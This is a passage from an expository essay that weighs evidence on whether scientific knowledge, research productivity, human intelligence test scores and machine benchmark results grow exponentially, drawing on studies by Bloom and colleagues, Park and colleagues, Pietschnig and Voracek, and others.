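Kang and colleagues also tested this without using citations. They collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960, using a Wikipedia list and expert advice, and measured the time from the statement of each conjecture to its proof. The times ranged from two years for the art gallery problem to 387 for Kepler's conjecture on packing spheres. They averaged the times by year of proof, which gave 32 data points, and found no clear trend using four statistical tests. They concluded that mathematicians have been acquiring knowledge at a steady pace.

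The conclusion does not follow, because the time it takes to solve a problem doesn't measure how many problems are solved. If twice as many mathematicians posed and proved twice as many conjectures, the average wait could stay the same while knowledge grew twice as fast. The list also leaves out conjectures that are still open, many of which have already waited longer than the average. And with waits this varied, 32 points could easily fail to show a real trend.

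Counting proofs would address the question more directly. Wikipedia's list of proved conjectures has ten proofs from each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, and nineteen from the 2000s. These counts don't grow exponentially, but they mostly reflect which conjectures were famous enough to be listed.

### Rescher's law and the counting of concepts

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed a similar relation in *Scientific Progress* (1978). His law of logarithmic returns holds that the number of first-rate discoveries, F, grows with the logarithm of the total volume of scientific work, V:

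F = a log V

Each tenfold increase in volume then brings the same number of further major discoveries, so if V grows exponentially, F grows linearly. Rescher started from the impression that major discoveries had arrived at a roughly constant rate while scientific effort grew exponentially, so the law is more a summary of his judgement about history than a measurement.

Rescher also allowed for lesser grades of work, and took the number of merely important findings to grow as the square root of V. That growth is still exponential, but at half the rate, so if the number of papers doubles every 13 years, the number of important findings doubles every 26. On his account, knowledge therefore grows exponentially or linearly depending on how important a finding must be to count. Price had a comparable rule for people, that half of a community's output comes from the square root of its members.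 *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) calls this perhaps the field's most famous observation. By this rule, 100 people produce half the output of a community of 10,000, and only 1,000 produce half the output of one a hundred times larger.

Milojević's counts of concepts come closer to measuring content directly. She extracts phrases such as "scanning tunnelling microscopy" from the titles of papers, ignoring general words such as "study". She then takes a batch of 10,000 phrases, from about 3,000 papers published in the same year, and counts how many are different. Keeping the batch the same size prevents the growing volume of papers from inflating the result. This count, which she calls "cognitive extent", grew linearly over the twentieth century, fastest in 1945–51 and in 1958–65, after the launch of Sputnik. Its growth has slowed since 2004 and stopped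 in some years. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) also reports exponential growth in papers but linear growth in distinct phrases, and adds that Wikipedia had matured by 2006.

But a batch of 10,000 phrases can contain at most 10,000 different ones. To see how this limit affects the curve, suppose all concepts are equally common and their number keeps doubling.

| Concepts in use | Different ones expected in a batch of 10,000 | Gain from the last doubling |
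|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,454 | – |
| 5,000 | 4,323 | 1,869 |
| 10,000 | 6,321 | 1,998 |
| 20,000 | 7,869 | 1,548 |
| 40,000 | 8,848 | 979 |
| 80,000 | 9,400 | 552 |

Exponential growth in concepts would look nearly linear at first and then appear to stagnate. Real concepts are far from equally common, so the table does not describe the data. Even so, we cannot measure how fast the total number of concepts has grown by counting those in a fixed batch.

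Comparisons between fields are more reliable. The range of concepts is still widening in physics, astronomy and biology, but has stopped widening in chemistry, engineering and the earth sciences. In medicine it has narrowed since about 2009, and a ceiling on the measure could not cause a fall. China published the most papers in 2019, but they covered a narrower range of concepts than papers from France, Germany or the United States. The growth in papers from China therefore probably added less variety than expected from its share of papers.

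Others find that growth has been slower than linear. In *Are ‘Flow of Ideas’ and ‘Research Productivity’ in secular decline?*, Sornette and Cauwels (2022) built an index of new ideas in the physical and life sciences in continental Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States from 1750 to 1988. The flow of new ideas rose in waves that coincided with the industrial revolutions, then declined from the early 1970s, so the stock of ideas kept growing but by less each year. Because the series ends in 1988, the decline covers less than two decades and might be a trough between two waves.

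### Crowded fields and disruptive papers

One explanation for slower progress is that researchers cannot keep up with each other's papers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In subjects with more papers per year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changed more slowly. Chu and Evans argue that overloaded readers and reviewers rely on well-known work, so a new idea has little time to gain a following before more papers appear.

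In the growth model, crowding lowers λ, the exponent on research effort. This is a different problem from running out of easy discoveries, so better ways of sorting papers might help. But the study measures attention, and a field could keep learning new things while still citing the same classics for its methods.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made a broader claim in *Nature* in 2023, after studying 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, which measures whether later authors cite a paper instead of its sources or together with them:

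CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, j is the number that cite both it and its references, and k is the number that cite only its references. With i = 30, j = 10 and k = 60, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 means that the paper completely displaced its predecessors, and a score of −1 means that it only consolidated them. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. According to *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, the usual inference from this decline, that modern papers contribute less original knowledge, is controversial.

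Holst and colleagues (2024) traced the decline to faulty data. If a database lists no references for a paper, j and k are both zero, and any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such entries were common for older papers and became rarer as record-keeping improved, which pulled the average down. Holst and colleagues checked the original papers and found that most did have references. A plotting error had left the entries without references out of the published charts, though they remained in the calculations. The decline appeared even in networks with randomly shuffled citations. Tijssen and colleagues report that replications have found either no decline or a much weaker one.

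This reply seems strong because it explains both the fall and why the original checks missed its cause. Park, Leahey and Funk also reported that the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed about the same, though people quote this less often. If that finding holds up under the same scrutiny, it is another case of linear growth, because the total rises by about the same amount each year.

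The dispute also affects the knowledge index. Funk co-authored the 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, who treat the link between disruptive papers and bends in the curve as support for their index. They counted only papers with at least one recorded reference, which avoids the worst of the problem but doesn't protect the index itself. As databases record more references, the chains that the index depends on get longer, so the index rises even if the science stays the same.

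### The case for exponential knowledge

Few people who believe that knowledge grows exponentially offer measurements of it. Shkliarevsky (2022), in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*, argues that counts from particular industries and fields are too selective to settle the question. He derives exponential growth from a general theory of creation, in which the process that drives evolution also produces human knowledge. This theory might explain exponential growth if measurements showed it, but it can't replace those measurements.

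More concretely, he argues, following the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, that new ideas are mostly combinations of old ones. A hundred ideas form 4,950 possible pairs, and two hundred form 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If people tried every pair and a fixed share of them worked, knowledge would grow even faster than exponentially. Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that people don't try them all, and blame "our inability to process all the new ideas fast enough". If scientists can test only a fixed number of pairs each year, new ideas arrive at a constant rate, however many pairs remain untested. Knowledge can then grow exponentially only if the capacity for testing does too.

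The best argument on this side is that the knowledge index is measured in bits, which are logarithmic, like decibels. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities that someone can tell apart, so linear growth in bits is exponential growth in possibilities. Kang and colleagues could have reported 2ᴷ instead of K and concluded that knowledge was growing exponentially.

Rescher's law leaves the same choice open. Suppose that every further major discovery takes a fixed percentage more effort than the one before. With N researchers, discoveries F then accumulate at the rate

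dF/dt = kN e^(−cF)

where k and c are constants. Now measure knowledge as A = e^(cF) instead, so that each major discovery multiplies it by the same factor. The equation becomes

dA/dt = ckN

This is the growth model with φ = 0, in which existing knowledge neither helps nor hinders. If N grows exponentially, A eventually grows exponentially at the same rate while F grows linearly, and both describe the same history. Counting papers or citations cannot show which is the right measure of knowledge, because that depends on whether one thinks a major discovery adds to what people can do or multiplies it. If the number of researchers stayed constant, A would grow only linearly and F only logarithmically, so growth would slow in percentage terms on either measure.

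## Research productivity

Exponential progress can come from knowledge that speeds its own growth or from a research workforce that grows exponentially. The results look the same on a graph, so telling the two apart also requires data on research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues collected such data for computer chips, crops, medicine, listed companies and the American economy as a whole in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). In almost every case, research effort rose steeply while the growth it produced stayed level or slowed. The final version, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, has the same headline figure for chips.

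Their method starts from an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average earnings of university-educated men. This is how many of these men the money could have hired, even if some of it paid for equipment. It also adjusts for talent to the extent that pay reflects talent, since a researcher paid half the average counts as half a researcher. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If a field grows by 4% a year with 100 effective researchers and later needs 400 to grow by 4%, its research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

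In the growth model with λ = 1, research productivity equals kW^(φ−1), which stays constant only if φ = 1. Kurzweil assumes that φ = 1, as do many economists, following a 1990 model by Paul Romer. Measuring research productivity therefore tests the assumption directly.

### The effort behind Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues assume that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014. That is growth of 35% a year compounded continuously, or 41% compounded annually. They added up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years.

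We can work out φ from these figures. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If research productivity is proportional to W^(φ−1), then

(3 × 10⁶)^(φ−1) = 1/18

which gives φ ≈ 0.8. The table assumes that research effort grew at a steady rate. Its last column uses the growth model to calculate what the researchers of 1971 would have achieved if their number had never risen.

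| Year | Transistors per chip (1971 = 1) | Research effort (1971 = 1) | Research productivity (1971 = 100%) | Transistors per chip with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1981 | 32 | 2.0 | 51% | 14 |
| 1991 | 1,024 | 3.8 | 26% | 77 |
| 2001 | 32,768 | 7.5 | 13% | 280 |
| 2014 | 3 million | 18 | 6% | 1,000 |

The second column makes a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic axis and doesn't show the steep fall in the fourth. If effort had stayed constant, chips would still have improved a thousandfold, but the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to eight. If φ had been 1, multiplying effort by 18 would have multiplied the growth rate by 18, and by 2014 transistor counts would have been doubling every six weeks.

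### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better corn seed rose 23-fold. Because yields also grew more slowly, the productivity of that research fell even more, by a factor of 52. If the count includes work on pesticides and herbicides, corn research rose only about fivefold and its productivity fell by a factor of 12. Cotton was the only crop whose research became more productive on this broader count.

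Pharmaceutical research rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend until it rose late in the period. Research productivity fell to one-eleventh of its original level by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth of that level. For particular diseases, Bloom and colleagues compare the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. Each cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and to just over one in 2006. But productivity had risen in the decade before 1985. If all publications on cancer count as research, it fell by a factor of only 1.2 between 1975 and 2006.

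The company data show a similar decline. Among 469 listed firms with three decades of data, research effort rose about fourfold while its productivity, measured by sales growth, fell by a factor of nine. This is weaker evidence because a company's growth usually slows as it matures, regardless of what its researchers discover.

For the whole economy, research productivity can be measured as growth in total factor productivity (TFP) divided by research effort. TFP is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Its growth has fallen by less than half since the 1930s, but research effort has risen 23-fold, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At this rate, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. This measure of effort includes spending on books and films, but the number of American researchers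 has risen by a similar amount.

### Estimates of φ

Bloom and colleagues report diminishing returns as a parameter β, which equals 1 − φ. They calculate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in results. For chips this is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. The table converts their estimates to φ. The last column shows how long the growth rate would take to halve if research effort stopped rising. In the growth model, this time equals one divided by the yearly fall in research productivity.

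| What grows | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | φ | Years for growth to halve with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.8 | 15 |
| Sales of listed firms | Three decades | −11.1% | −0.1 | 9 |
| American TFP | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | −2.4 | 19 |
| Wheat yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | −5.8 | 16 |
| Corn yield (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | −6.2 | 10 |
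| Cotton yield (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | 1.9 | Growth would speed up |

With φ below 1, growth would continue if research effort stayed constant, but each halving of the growth rate would take twice as long as the one before. For chips, the doubling time would reach four years after 15 years of constant effort and eight years after about 44. The cotton figure, taken literally, would mean infinite yields at a finite date, which shows how noisy these estimates can be.

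The values of φ also depend on the unit. If we measured chips by how many transistors fit along one edge, which is the square root of the number on the chip, the growth rate would halve and φ would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. So the values of −6 for corn and 0.8 for chips don't mean that corn researchers face a problem several times harder. But such a change of unit cannot move φ from below 1 to above it. The choice of wage series matters little. In *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) tried two others, which raised φ for the economy to about −1.5 and left it at 0.8 for chips.

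A larger uncertainty is that the method attributes the entire fall in research productivity to the growing stock of knowledge. Research may also have become less productive because of bureaucracy, companies spending money to protect old products, or a decline in basic science. Those changes would lower k in the model rather than φ, and better policy might reverse them.

### Percentages or absolute gains

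Alexey Guzey, a critic of the research system, and several co-authors object that the chip result depends on comparing percentage growth in transistors with the absolute number of researchers (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*). By their count, chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity would have risen 64,000-fold.

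Scott Alexander reports in *Is Science Slowing Down?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, that many people at a conference raised this objection with Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors. Webb replied that a discovery naturally improves chips by a percentage. If a new material makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension, 5% more of them fit on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred or a million before.

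Webb's answer is plausible for chips, but both calculations are consistent with φ = 0.8. The absolute gain per researcher is proportional to W^φ, so it rises whenever φ is above 0. The percentage gain is proportional to W^(φ−1), so it falls whenever φ is below 1. Chip designers could add far more transistors in 2014 because they were building on much better chips, but this advantage did not grow fast enough to keep the percentage rate constant without more researchers. The percentage gain is the right test of Kurzweil's claim that knowledge sustains exponential growth. It is less suited to the everyday question of whether ideas are getting harder to find, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

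Outside chips, research productivity usually falls whether growth is measured in percentages or absolute amounts. Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields, and American total factor productivity since 1950, have grown linearly. But if yields rise by the same number of bushels each year while corn-seed research grows 23-fold, the absolute gain per researcher falls to 1/23 of what it was. Linear growth therefore strengthens the case that exponential growth is getting harder, as Bloom and colleagues say in a reply published with the critique.

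The evidence from medicine is more ambiguous. Bloom and colleagues switch to absolute gains here because life expectancy has risen roughly linearly. Guzey and colleagues suggest that each extra year of life should count as more ideas than the last, because death rates climb steeply with age. On that assumption, medical research became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006. But this method counts a year of life as more ideas when it is harder to add, so ideas per researcher can rise even while each researcher adds fewer years.

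Alexander accepts the data but thinks nobody should have expected anything else. He calculates that economic growth would now be about 50% a year if it had kept pace with the number of researchers since 1930. He doubts that today's hundred thousand psychologists will produce a hundred thousand textbook insights in a generation, though ten early psychologists may have produced ten. He also doubts that bad institutions explain the pattern, since they would have had to get steadily worse in every field since ancient Athens. He prefers the explanation that researchers make the easy discoveries first. A man experimenting with urine discovered phosphorus in 1669, while discovering element 117 took an international team using facilities in Tennessee and two Russian cities. Some of his comparisons are guesswork, especially those with Athens, but the calculation for economic growth is hard to dispute,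 and it is evidence against φ = 1.

### Whether the chip figure counts the wrong research

Large technology companies do research on many things besides denser chips. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. When Bloom and colleagues weight each firm's spending by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors, the rise in research effort falls from 18-fold to eightfold. Broader counts give a rise of up to 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise, mainly because Intel was new and accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

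Guzey and colleagues show that further adjustments could eliminate the increase in research effort. They halve the eightfold rise to fourfold because semiconductor research now also covers solar cells and sensors. They then suppose that the best engineers left for software, making the average researcher a quarter as productive, which cancels the rest of the rise. Finally, they suppose that ageing companies make research twice as hard, and conclude that chip ideas could have become twice as easy to find. They present this as a test of the result's robustness, and say they find it implausible that effort really stayed constant.

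Only the first adjustment concerns misattributed research. Ageing companies would be a reason research productivity fell, not evidence that it didn't. The argument about talent is better, because pay may not reflect ability. Steve Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computers, earned $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. But the fourfold decline in average ability is a guess.

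Even large errors in counting research effort barely change φ, because the number of transistors grew so much. An eightfold rise in effort gives 0.86 and a 26-fold rise gives 0.78. If effort had only doubled, φ would be 0.95, still slightly below Kurzweil's value. If chip makers benefited from uncounted research in other fields, the true effort was larger than the count.

### New product lines

Research productivity could fall in every existing field without falling overall if people keep opening new ones. Steam power gave way to electricity, and semiconductors and gene editing followed. Kurzweil makes a similar argument for exponential growth in computing. He expects progress with each method to level off and another method to replace it. The figures for chips cannot disprove his argument, because they cover only one method, the integrated circuit.

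Bloom and colleagues answer with economy-wide figures, which include gains from new fields as well as old ones. If new fields had made up for the decline in old ones, economic growth would have risen with research effort, and it did not. They admit that this argument would fail if all the additional researchers had worked on improving existing products, while a constant number kept inventing new ones as successfully as before. They consider this unlikely, because a growing population would presumably put more people to work on inventing new products if that work were still so productive.

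This answer depends on TFP, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, though few people would say its technology had regressed. Recessions and bad management also affect TFP, and it largely leaves out free products such as Wikipedia.

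These are good reasons to distrust the precise estimate of −2.4 for the economy, but they don't make φ = 1 plausible. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true growth would have to be near Alexander's 50% a year, so official statistics would have to miss almost all of it.

### More patents per dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. For *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first released in 2025, they matched patents to the records of all private American employers from 1977 to 2021. They also found that research spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But they separate two steps that Bloom and colleagues combine: turning research into ideas and turning ideas into growth.

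They measure ideas by patents and find no decline in the first step. Patents per research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. Among listed companies, the group in Bloom's sample, the simple count of patents per dollar fell, but the count adjusted for quality rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.5% at the start of the period and by almost 5% at the end. The second step did not weaken either, since firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker throughout the period. Growth from other sources declined, especially after 2002. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes this decline to markets, in which innovative firms now struggle to win customers from established ones.

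Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find. They also suggest that firms may now learn less from each other's discoveries, which would reduce growth without showing up in a firm's own patents.

Their results seriously challenge the claim that researchers produce fewer ideas, but give less support to the claim that knowledge grows exponentially by itself. As they note, Romer's model predicts that patents per researcher will increase in proportion to the total stock of ideas. A smaller increase shows that φ is above 0, but not that it equals 1. Their regressions also relate a firm's growth to percentage growth in its patents. If that relationship holds, a firm that gains the same number of patents every year will grow more and more slowly.

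### What made hardware grow so fast

When research effort grows at a steady rate n, growth settles at λn/(1 − φ). With λ = 1, the chip figures give 6.8%/0.2, or 34% a year. For the American economy, research effort grew by 4.3% a year and φ was −2.4, which gives about 1.3%. If the economy's research effort had grown as fast as the chip industry's, growth would still be only 2% a year. Most of the difference between chips and the economy comes from how much each round of research achieved, so the speed of Moore's law is weak evidence of how fast other knowledge grows.

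Chip makers sustained Moore's law by doubling their research effort every ten years, so it isn't an example of knowledge growing exponentially by itself either. Keeping up that pace for 43 years after 2014 would take 324 times the effort of 1971. Unless AI systems take over much of the work, the supply of researchers and money will eventually limit the growth in effort. If effort grew by only 1% a year and φ stayed at 0.8, growth in transistor numbers would slowly fall to 5% a year, a doubling every 14 years.

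## Human intelligence test scores

Counts of researchers don't show whether each generation is more intelligent than the last. If it were, the same number of researchers could discover more. Scores on intelligence tests rose for most of the twentieth century, but psychologists report them in a unit that cannot express exponential growth.

### How test makers produce an IQ score

A test maker first gives the questions to a large sample of people that resembles the whole population. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) explains that the sample's average result becomes an IQ of 100, and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely results spread, becomes 15 points. If the results follow a bell curve, someone with an IQ of 115 did better than 84% of the sample, and someone with 130 did better than about 98%. When the raw results don't follow a bell curve, test makers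 often rank them and give each rank the score it would have on a bell curve.

An IQ is therefore a position in a reference group. On a perfect bell curve, only one person in about 77 billion would score 200, which is nine times the world's population. The score would show how rare such a performance is, but it would not mean that the person was twice as intelligent as someone who scores 100.

Percentage growth has no meaning on this scale either. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wechsler test for children to study changes between generations. The whole test has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, while each subtest has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. The same improvement of one standard deviation from the average therefore raises the overall score by 15% but a subtest score by 30%.

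To say that intelligence grows exponentially, we need another unit. The number of correct answers has a true zero, but it also has a ceiling. The Danish army's test has 78 questions, so recruits who average 40 cannot double their score. The Swedish army's newest test, which Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, describe, offers a better candidate. It uses the Rasch model, in which

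odds of a correct answer = e^(θ − b)

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. Adding one unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 on every question. Odds have a true zero, so "twice the odds" is meaningful, and a steady rise in θ is exponential growth in the odds. But this applies only to test questions. For someone who already gets 90% of such questions right, doubling the odds raises the figure only to about 95%.

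### The Flynn effect

Test makers reset the average to 100 with each new version, which hides any change between generations. Researchers can measure the change by giving the same people an old and a new version. If those people average 100 on the new test and 106 on one from twenty years earlier, scores have risen by about 3 points per decade. Researchers can also give an unchanged test to successive generations, as some armies do. In the 1980s, James Flynn used both methods to document rising scores in many countries, a trend now known as the Flynn effect.

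Pietschnig and Voracek combined 219 studies from 1909 to 2013, covering almost four million people in 31 countries. Scores rose an average of 2.8 points per decade, or about 30 points over the period. They rose by 4.1 points per decade on reasoning tests, such as continuing a series of numbers, and by 2.1 points on knowledge tests, such as vocabulary. An earlier meta-analysis by Trahan and colleagues (2014), summarized in Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, found a similar rise of 2.93 points per decade on two families of tests, with no sign of slowing.

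Pietschnig and Voracek found that score gains slowed. A straight line roughly fits the scores over the century, but lines with several bends fit significantly better. The table gives the gain in points per decade for each stretch between bends.

| Full test | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1920s: 0.8 | 1924–35: 9.3 | 1912–37: 2.6 |
| 1920s to 1935: 7.2 | 1935–38: 5.8 | 1937–48: 0.4 |
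| 1935–47: 2.1 | 1938–52: 2.0 | 1948–62: 3.6 |
| 1947–76: 3.0 | 1952–85: 4.3 | 1962–87: 3.0 |
| Since 1976: 2.3 | 1985–2013: 2.2 | 1987–2011: 0.4 |

Gains slowed during the Second World War, recovered, then slowed again in all three columns. We cannot calculate a doubling time from these points, but the gains did not keep getting larger.

The odds of a correct answer allow a rough comparison with computing. If the standard deviation of ability on some test were one Rasch unit, a steady gain of 2.8 points per decade would double the odds every 37 years. If it were two units, the odds would double every 19 years. Either way, they would take more than ten times as long to double as computing per dollar, which now doubles every 1.7 years.

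### Slowing and reversal

Scores have begun to fall in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

The best-known evidence comes from Norway, where the average score of male conscripts began to fall with those born after 1975. One proposed explanation was genetic, for example that less intelligent parents were having more children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested this by comparing full brothers born between 1962 and 1991. If only the mix of families were changing, the national average would fall, but brothers born years apart would score the same on average. Instead, both the earlier rise and the later fall appeared between brothers. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*,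 a summary of the study, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) conclude that this rules out genetic explanations, but they leave open which environmental causes were responsible.

Comparing brothers cannot rule out a change in the test itself, because brothers of different ages took it in different years. According to Wahlkrantz and Melin, the Norwegian army converted the arithmetic section to multiple choice in the 1990s, when the first men born after 1975 were reaching conscription age. A recent check of the reasoning section found that it measures high scorers poorly and may have a ceiling, which could hide further gains but would not by itself make scores fall.

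Newer German data show a faster decline. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, analysed the scores of 19,474 pupils aged about 15 who took a short test of reasoning with geometric figures in 2012, 2018 or 2022. Average scores fell by 5.1 to 5.7 points over those ten years, depending on the method. The published rate is 4.7 to 5.2 points per decade because the researchers counted 2012 to 2022 as eleven years. Most of the fall came before 2018.

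Pupils took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers afterwards, so the change of format coincided with the largest drop. Oberleiter and colleagues reject the format as an explanation for the drop because a statistical check showed that the questions worked in the same way in all three years. The check is good at detecting questions that become harder relative to the others, but it would probably miss a change that made every question slightly harder. The format may therefore still explain part of the fall.

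Not all recent test scores have fallen. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports that between 1992 and 2016, Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers gained 3.2 points per decade in verbal fluency but lost 3.0 points in verbal analogies. The group is small and highly selected, but its results suggest that a country's scores need not all rise or fall together.

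*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* suggests that improvements in areas such as nutrition and schooling may be bringing diminishing returns. That would explain a levelling-off in scores and fit a logistic curve. But a logistic curve never turns down, so if the declines are real, they need a separate cause.

### What the gains consist of

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this correlation as a general factor, g. Some call the Flynn effect "hollow" if it reflects gains in particular skills instead of g.

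If g had risen, subtests more closely related to it should have gained more. Pietschnig and Voracek found the reverse, but their finding depends on treating knowledge tests as the closest to g and reasoning tests as the furthest from it. Giangrande and colleagues tested the question more directly, using the scores of 1,187 American twins aged 7 to 15. The twins took three successive versions of the Wechsler test between 1957 and 1999, and overall scores rose by about 3 points per decade. The researchers then estimated how much each subtest should have gained if only g had risen.

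Eight of the eleven subtests departed from this prediction. Coding, in which children copy symbols at speed, gained 3.25 points per decade more than predicted, while vocabulary gained 3.25 points less. These figures are uncertain because a model with a single general factor fitted the data poorly. It scored about 0.62 on a common index of fit, and researchers usually look for 0.95. The poor fit is also a reason to doubt that one number can describe the change.

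Giangrande and colleagues nevertheless reject the word "hollow". They point out that the harm from iodine deficiency or a brain injury doesn't follow g exactly either, and nobody dismisses it as unimportant. This is a good defence of the gains' practical value, but it doesn't support the claim that intelligence grows at a definite rate. Different abilities have risen at different rates, and some may now be falling.

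The psychologist Ulric Neisser pointed out that, by the standards of 1997, American children in 1932 had an average IQ of about 80, and nearly a quarter would have counted as "deficient". It is hard to believe that so many of them had an intellectual disability, so a 20-point difference between generations probably doesn't mean the same as a 20-point difference between two people today.

Schooling explains part of the rise. Pietschnig and Voracek note that knowledge scores rose, as longer schooling would predict, and that adults gained more than children on reasoning and spatial tests. But the largest gains were in reasoning, which depends least on what schools teach, and even infants' scores rose. Test-takers have also become more willing to guess, though researchers who corrected for guessing still found substantial gains. Living conditions matter too. In rural Kenya, scores rose by roughly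 25 points between 1984 and 1998, or about 1.8 points a year. Such rapid gains look more like catching up than a pace any population could sustain.

### Groups, tools and institutions

One objection to measuring individual brains is that people now work in larger groups, with better tools and longer training, so their effective intelligence might grow exponentially even if no individual gets cleverer.

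Kurzweil writes in his 2001 essay that, over 120 years, American spending per school pupil rose tenfold after inflation and the number of college students rose a hundredfold. Those are doubling times of about 36 and 18 years. He calls this "exponential growth in education and learning", but the figures measure spending and enrolment, not how much pupils learned.

Psychologists have measured the intelligence of groups directly. Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2010 that when 699 people worked on varied tasks in groups of two to five, groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A group's performance depended only weakly on its members' individual intelligence, and more on how well they read each other's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation. But in 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual IQ explained most of the differences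 between groups. Both studies compared groups from the same period, so they cannot show whether groups in general are improving over time.

The time people need to complete a task with a tool is a good measure of the tool, because time has a true zero. By this measure, computers have made people far better at arithmetic, but the parts of the work they still do themselves limit the gain. If a project takes nine hours of calculation and one hour of deciding what to calculate, a computer that makes the calculation instantaneous speeds up the project only tenfold, and doubling the computer's speed again adds nothing.

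Research productivity is the nearest thing to a long record for institutions, and it fell in most of the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied. Better organization and tools may have slowed the decline, but they did not prevent it.

### Kurzweil's "standstill"

Kurzweil writes that "for all practical purposes biological intelligence is at a standstill", with all human thinking fixed at about 10²⁶ calculations per second, so he doesn't claim that human brains follow his law. The total is not quite fixed, because it depends on the number of brains, and the world's population grew from about 1.6 billion to 6.1 billion during the twentieth century, doubling roughly every 52 years. The Flynn effect doesn't change the total, because his estimate assigns every brain the same number of neurons and connections.

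Compared with computing, human intelligence test scores can still fairly be described as standing still. Kurzweil's claim that intelligence grows exponentially therefore rests on machines and on people who merge with them. He imagines future scientists who are "a thousand times more intelligent" than today's and think a thousand times faster, and concludes that one year of their work would be like a millennium. That result comes entirely from their speed, not their greater intelligence. He then imagines scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, who make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so speed alone accounts for this figure too.

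## Measured growth in machine intelligence

If the exponential growth of intelligence has to come from machines, their test results should show it. Scores have risen steeply since 2023, but the shape of the rise depends on the unit of measurement, even for largely the same models over the same years. The percentage of correct answers flattens as it approaches 100, the best-known index that combines many tests rises in roughly a straight line, and the length of the tasks that models can complete grows exponentially.

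### Percentages of correct answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that researchers can no longer use it to tell strong models apart.

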